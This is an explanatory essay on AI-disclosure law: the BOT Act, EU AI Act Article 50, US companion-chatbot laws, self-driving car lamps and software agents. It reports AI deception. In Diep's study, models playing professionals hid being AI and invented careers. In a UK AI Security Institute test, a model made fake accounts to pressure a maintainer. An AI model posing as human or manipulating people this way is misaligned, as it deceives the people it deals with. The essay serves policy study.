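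California's BOT Act lets a bot campaign for votes if it carries a clear notice. The results of Gallegos and colleagues suggest that such a bot could keep most of its power to persuade. A label might still help against the faked consensus that worried EFF, because readers could discount bots when judging how many people hold a view. The experiment did not test this, since it showed each person only one message.

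Some American states now require companion chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are machines. People who are attached to such a chatbot usually know this already, as Weizenbaum's secretary did, but a reminder could still change how they feel. Customers in the sales experiment thought the bot less empathetic once they knew what it was. A similar reaction might weaken an unhealthy dependence, but it might equally deprive someone of one of their few comforts. Experiments that give strangers a single notice cannot show which is more likely. A trial would need to follow attached users for weeks, with and without reminders, and measure their distress and their contact with other people.

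### Whether systems tell the truth when asked

People can miss or forget a notice at the start of a conversation. California's failed 2025 bill would also have required bots to answer truthfully when asked if they were machines. Whether bots answer truthfully depends heavily on their instructions.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models played a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician, and answered four questions about their expertise. With no role, or as an AI assistant, they acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8 per cent of answers. In the professional roles, they did so in 36.2 per cent. When the first question was how the "neurosurgeon" had acquired its knowledge, the models disclosed in only 3.8 per cent of conversations. In one conversation,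 the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

Diep then tried different wordings of the instructions for the neurosurgeon role. Adding a sentence that told the model to be honest if asked about its true nature raised the disclosure rate from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent, and calling the role a role-play lowered it to 12.4 per cent. Most models disclosed more often with the sentence about their true nature, but at least one disclosed less often. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often than smaller ones.

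None of the four questions asked directly whether the model was an AI, so failing to mention it was not always a lie. The instructions also gave the models a human career, so the models were partly following instructions when they invented details. Diep tried only one wording for each role, used another language model to classify the answers, and did not test closed models. Even so, a regulator who tested these systems without their professional roles would have found almost perfect disclosure and missed the problem.

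A rule requiring truthful answers also has to specify which questions it covers. *RealityTest* describes an earlier project that collected more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?", and adds questions people wrote or spoke in five languages. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) focuses on direct questions such as "Are you an AI?", and its approach is meant to allow immersive role-play. A rule limited to direct questions is easier to test, but it wouldn't cover a patient who asks where the surgeon trained. A patient who doesn't suspect the surgeon is a machine is more likely to ask that than a direct question.

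### The case for withholding the answer

In *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?* (2023), the legal scholar Orly Lobel argues that people do not always need to know, and that whether they do depends on what disclosure is for. People may feel that dignity entitles them to know, or to have a human decide their case. They may want control over machines, help in judging whether to trust advice, or assurance that a photograph is authentic. Lobel also lists privacy, the experience of art, and ownership. Disclosure can serve one of these aims while working against another.

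Her main example is trust. In an experiment she cites, physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, all of it from humans. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it appeared to come from an AI. The label could therefore do harm if the advice is good and the aim is a correct diagnosis. But some of the advice in the experiment was wrong, and rating advice lower doesn't necessarily lead to a worse diagnosis. Doctors also can't watch for the mistakes AI programs tend to make if they don't know that a program produced the advice. The example also has little bearing on impersonation.

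Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, ask whether there are ethical situations in which the answer should stay hidden. They suggest four:

- training someone, such as a therapist or a dancer, to deal with other people
- a show in which the audience's uncertainty is part of the point
- developing a system that must learn from people who behave as they would with another human
- research on how humans and machines behave

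They leave out conflict and fraud, and also social media and dating sites, where most worries about impersonation arise.

In most of these cases people can agree beforehand not to know. A trainee therapist can accept that some practice patients will be machines without learning which ones, much as Jones and Bergen's interrogators did. The third case is harder because the person has to believe that the partner is human. Bots in everyday use raise a similar difficulty. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree in advance on a policy that allowed some deception. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to see the musicians because it expects to choose better players. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect.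 Unlike the jury, someone who takes a bot for a person doesn't know that they are missing information.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues produced some of the best evidence for concealment, yet they hold that the choice between disclosure and concealment belongs to the people who interact with the machine, as a matter of autonomy and dignity. A right to know based on those values does not depend on better outcomes, just as a patient's right to refuse treatment does not depend on choosing well. In el-Showk (2019), *Human bias burdens bots*, a news report on the study, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped for a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, declined to take a side on the ethics but said a blanket policy might not suit every objective.

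Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in sales to a subjective bias against machines, because the chatbots were objectively competent. This is open to a similar dispute, since the competence they measured was skill at selling, which benefits the company first. About four-fifths of sales disappeared when customers learned they were talking to a chatbot, so that fact probably mattered to them, and a company that hides it makes sales that many of those customers would have refused. Some may have misjudged the chatbot, while others may have preferred to buy from a person. An experiment could help separate these explanations by telling customers the truth after an undisclosed call and asking whether they still wanted what they had bought.

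## 2024–2026: disclosure duties in Europe and the American states, and for cars and software agents

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 without waiting for proof that disclosure improves outcomes. Article 50, which sets the transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's guidelines, in *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), justify the article by saying that people who know they are dealing with an AI can make informed decisions, avoid relying on it too much and judge how far to trust it. The Commission also mentions autonomy, dignity, impersonation and fraud. Neither the article nor this explanation of it mentions Walsh.

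### What Article 50 requires

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 50* places the main duty on providers, the companies and other bodies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. They must design and develop any system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that it informs those people that they are interacting with an AI. The BOT Act applies to whoever uses a bot, not to its maker.

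Although the duty concerns design, it is closer to Walsh's identification clause than to his design clause, because a system may sound entirely human as long as it discloses that it is an AI. The notice must be clear, distinguishable from its surroundings, and given to each person no later than their first interaction with the system.

The European Commission rejects several kinds of notice as inadequate: a line in the terms and conditions, a distinctive tone, a remark that "this system uses LLMs", and a vague reference to an "assistant". Siri's reply to Walsh that it was an assistant and that nothing else mattered would therefore be inadequate.

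One prominent notice is usually enough, because people stop noticing banners they see too often. But the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where users are vulnerable, where they might grow attached to the system, or where being misled would harm them more, as with financial or health advice. A system must also disclose what it is when someone asks, and when the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused about it, which could cover a patient who asks one of Diep's AI "neurosurgeons" where it trained.

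The duty also partly solves the problem of written instructions that make a model pass for human when it would otherwise disclose that it is a machine. A provider must keep its system's disclosure working throughout the system's life, whoever the customer is. A company that modifies someone else's system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. Open-source systems are not exempt. However, Article 50 does not apply to a general-purpose model on its own, and the Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in disclosure.

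The duty applies only to systems that can hold a two-way exchange with a person and that interact with the person directly. An employee who drafts replies with an AI tool does not have to notify the customer under this paragraph, provided the employee properly reviews the replies and sends them. A company cannot avoid the duty just because a human could have stepped in. Simple rule-based replies do not count as AI, so the law might not cover a program like ELIZA, even though it fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

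### The exceptions, and who enforces the duty

Providers need not give notice if the machine's nature is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception sets a standard for whose mistakes about a machine's nature count, which Walsh left open. The European Commission borrows the "average consumer" from European consumer law, but tells providers to consider an average member of the system's foreseeable audience. If that audience includes children or people with cognitive disabilities, the provider must assume it is less able to recognise a machine.

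On this reading, the exception applies only where "almost no doubt" remains. People can know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one, and a chatbot open to the general public will seldom qualify. The Commission applies the exception to a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, and to computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if their nature is obvious to every player. It does not apply it to a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, a case very close to Walsh's example of the robot seal.

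That may be stricter than the article itself, which describes a fairly alert person. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

The other exception in the first paragraph covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, with safeguards for other people's rights. An undercover AI agent may therefore pose as a person, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public may not. The AI Act separately exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Walsh had come to think his own law might need the same exemption.

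The guidelines arrived late. In the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission approved their content but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, and said the guidelines would apply only once adopted. The Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now has the English text and 22 translations. It gives no date of formal adoption, but the Commission last updated it on 5 November 2026, which fits reports that it adopted the guidelines that day. The duty did not depend on the guidelines and had already applied for three months by then.

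Unlike the BOT Act, the AI Act specifies who enforces it, mainly national market surveillance authorities. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems, including those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

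### An answer on computer-generated text

Walsh thought the line for which automated texts need disclosure fell somewhere between stock tables and match reports. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the substance and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spelling check does not count as review. An automated report on company earnings would probably need a label if no editor had reviewed it. Walsh wanted to know whether a computer had written a text, but under this rule a reviewed article can go unlabelled, so its readers may not know that one did.

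Other provisions cover Walsh's remaining examples. A broadcaster would have to disclose synthetic commentary that passed for Lionel Messi's voice, because it would be a deepfake. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text, but those with systems already on the market in August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. A radio listener would not hear such a mark in piano music composed by a computer in the style of Chopin.

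### Companion chatbots in the American states

American states have legislated most actively on companion chatbots, whose users usually know that they are talking to a machine. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed laws on these chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027.

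All twelve require a clear notice that the user is communicating with an AI, and all require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They differ on when the notice is due:

- New York requires one at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) applies however obvious the machine is.
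- California requires a notice only where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. For users whom the operator knows to be minors, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* adds a notice in every case and, at least every three hours, a reminder that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.
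- Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. Washington's and Oregon's take effect on 1 January 2027.

Washington State comes closest to banning machines that pose as people. Its law will require providers to prevent a companion chatbot from expressly representing itself as human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Because the law covers only express claims, it arguably would not stop a chatbot from describing its childhood and its commute, though the user may well conclude that it is human.

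Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The broader wording in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska covers any bot that simulates human conversation. But every state except Hawaii makes exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses, so most of these laws would not cover the sales bot in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

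Rules for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. An operator that never asks can often claim not to know, although many of the laws also apply where it has reason to know. Colorado and Georgia will require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexually explicit content. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, California has since added an age assurance requirement, along with risk assessments and default settings that only a parent can change. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026.

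The National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as states whose disclosure laws cover more than companion chatbots. Within commerce, Maine's law is close to Walsh's idea. A business must notify consumers if it uses a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think the chatbot is human, even if the business did not mean to deceive. In Utah, many businesses need to disclose an AI only when a customer clearly asks.

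US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would bar minors from AI companions, require chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, and forbid chatbots to claim to be human.

### Lamps for self-driving cars

The Commission's list of interactive systems includes humanoid robots and robotic pets but not self-driving cars. Walsh's idea of a coloured light has made some progress through vehicle rules instead. In December 2023 California and Nevada allowed Mercedes-Benz to fit turquoise marker lamps that light up when its Drive Pilot system is driving, though California allowed them only on test vehicles. Walsh had suggested magenta, and he wanted the law to require the lamps rather than just allow them.

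The lamp can also help police, a use Walsh did not mention. Drive Pilot lets the driver look away from the road in some conditions, so an officer who sees a driver watching a film needs to know whether the car is in control. Several Chinese manufacturers fit similar lamps that come on with driver assistance systems, which a human must still supervise. Other road users could then take the colour to mean that the car is driving itself when a distracted person is supposed to be watching it.

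Large rotating sensors on the roof made early self-driving cars easy to recognise, and Walsh expected labels to become more necessary as the technology shrank. Robotaxis are still easy to recognise by their visible sensors and company colours. His argument now applies better to private cars that look ordinary and switch between human and automated driving during a journey.

In a British survey by Jack Stilgoe of University College London and his colleagues, nearly nine in ten people agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, but fewer than half of the experts they asked did. Public support for labels does not show that they prevent accidents, and some engineers have feared that labels could cause them. In 2016 Erik Coelingh of Volvo said the company would leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked because he was sure people would challenge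 marked ones by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way.

That risk follows from Walsh's own argument, since a driver who knows that an autonomous car will reliably stop can also take advantage of it. Coelingh was making a prediction, and he thought that comparing marked and unmarked cars would be scientifically interesting. Such a comparison would need to count near misses and aggressive manoeuvres, since asking people whether they like the lamps cannot show whether drivers take advantage of marked cars.

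### Agents that act for someone else

Unlike most chatbots, AI agents also deal with people who never chose to use them. The European Commission says that Article 50 covers agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will meet, so they should design and instruct it to identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

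The Commission adds that an agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This goes further than Walsh's proposal and helps a restaurant that wants to know who will be responsible for a cancelled booking. But the article requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could reasonably argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators did not enact. The requirement could also reveal the identity of a customer who has good reason to enquire anonymously.

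A software agent may interact only with a website and not with a person. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon said the agent accessed customers' accounts while appearing to be an ordinary Chrome browser, and wanted it to identify itself. Perplexity replied that an agent working at a user's request has the same permissions as the user. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court put it on hold.

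The case is about unauthorised access to computers, and Article 50 would not decide it, because a website is not a natural person. Walsh's identification clause might apply, since he wanted machines to identify themselves to other machines. But while a person who learns that a caller is a machine can decide what to do about it, a shop that can recognise agents can shut out every rival's agent at once, including those that serve its customers well. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so other companies' agents compete with it. A duty on agents to identify themselves would be easier to accept if shops were barred from turning them away without a good reason.

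Identification also has to be hard to fake. A browser's description of itself is a line of text that any program can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the internet company Cloudflare supports, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website can check which service sent them. The European Commission suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets, which can hold electronic certificates of an agent's identity and of what its owner has authorised it to do. Both methods let an honest agent prove what it is, but they don't expose an agent that offers no proof and behaves like a person unless websites demand proof from everyone. That would raise EFF's worry about anonymity again.

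AI systems sometimes pose as people without an operator deciding that they should. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, calls for a much broader rule, with American laws against presenting any machine output as human. He credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 2023 for outlawing "counterfeit people", and does not mention Walsh. Marcus was reacting to new deepfake videos and to a way of making OpenClaw, an open-source agent, phone people while pretending to be human. He also repeats a second-hand report of a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a fake video of Prime Minister Mark Carney.

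Marcus would forbid chatbots to use the first person and would ban deepfakes of living people's voices and images made without their express consent, except for obvious parody. The first-person ban is closer to Walsh's design clause than anything in Article 50 or the state laws, because it would change how a machine speaks throughout a conversation. It would also be easy to check. It is less clear whether the ban would help, because a chatbot that refers to itself in the third person can still be charming. In the United States, the ban would also face the free speech objections that narrowed the BOT Act.

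The fraud cases are the best reason to act quickly, but they are a weak argument for a disclosure duty, because someone who fakes a prime minister to steal money is already committing a crime and will not be deterred by a labelling rule. A duty on the companies that supply the tools is more likely to work, because most of them want to stay in business. It works less well for open-source software, because a thief can remove the notice.

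### Walsh's car-buying bot under four laws

Suppose you send a bot to negotiate for a car, as in Walsh's example, and it first meets a human dealer online. Walsh's law would require the bot to say at once that it is a machine. Article 50 has the same result, but the duty falls on the company that supplied the bot, and the Commission would also have the bot name you. Under the BOT Act, you would break the law if you had the bot pose as a person and invent a rival offer to get the sale, but probably not if it posed as a person and otherwise bargained truthfully. Washington's law on companion chatbots would not apply, because the bot is not trying to sustain a relationship.

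When your bot then meets the dealer's bot, Article 50 does not cover their exchange if the output is not intended to reach a person. But if the dealer's bot also serves the public, its provider must expect human visitors and should make it identify itself, so your bot would probably receive the notice anyway.

| Law | Your bot meets a human dealer | Your bot meets the dealer's bot |
|---|---|---|
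| Turing Red Flag law | Your bot identifies itself at the start and must not be easy to mistake for a person | Both bots identify themselves at the start, and the design clause applies to both |
| BOT Act | Disclosure needed only to avoid liability for deliberate deception aimed at a sale | Probably nothing |
| Article 50 | Your bot discloses that it is an AI and, in the Commission's view, whom it acts for | Nothing for a purely machine-to-machine exchange; notice if a person is reasonably likely to be involved |
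| Washington's companion chatbot law | Nothing | Nothing |

If the dealer's bot poses as a sales manager who cannot lower the price further, your bot may act on that claim and overpay. The BOT Act protects a "person", and a court would have to decide whether deceiving your bot amounts to deceiving you. The European Commission wants your bot to identify itself to you at key steps, including when it relies on another AI's output, but does not clearly require your bot to tell you that the sales manager was a machine.
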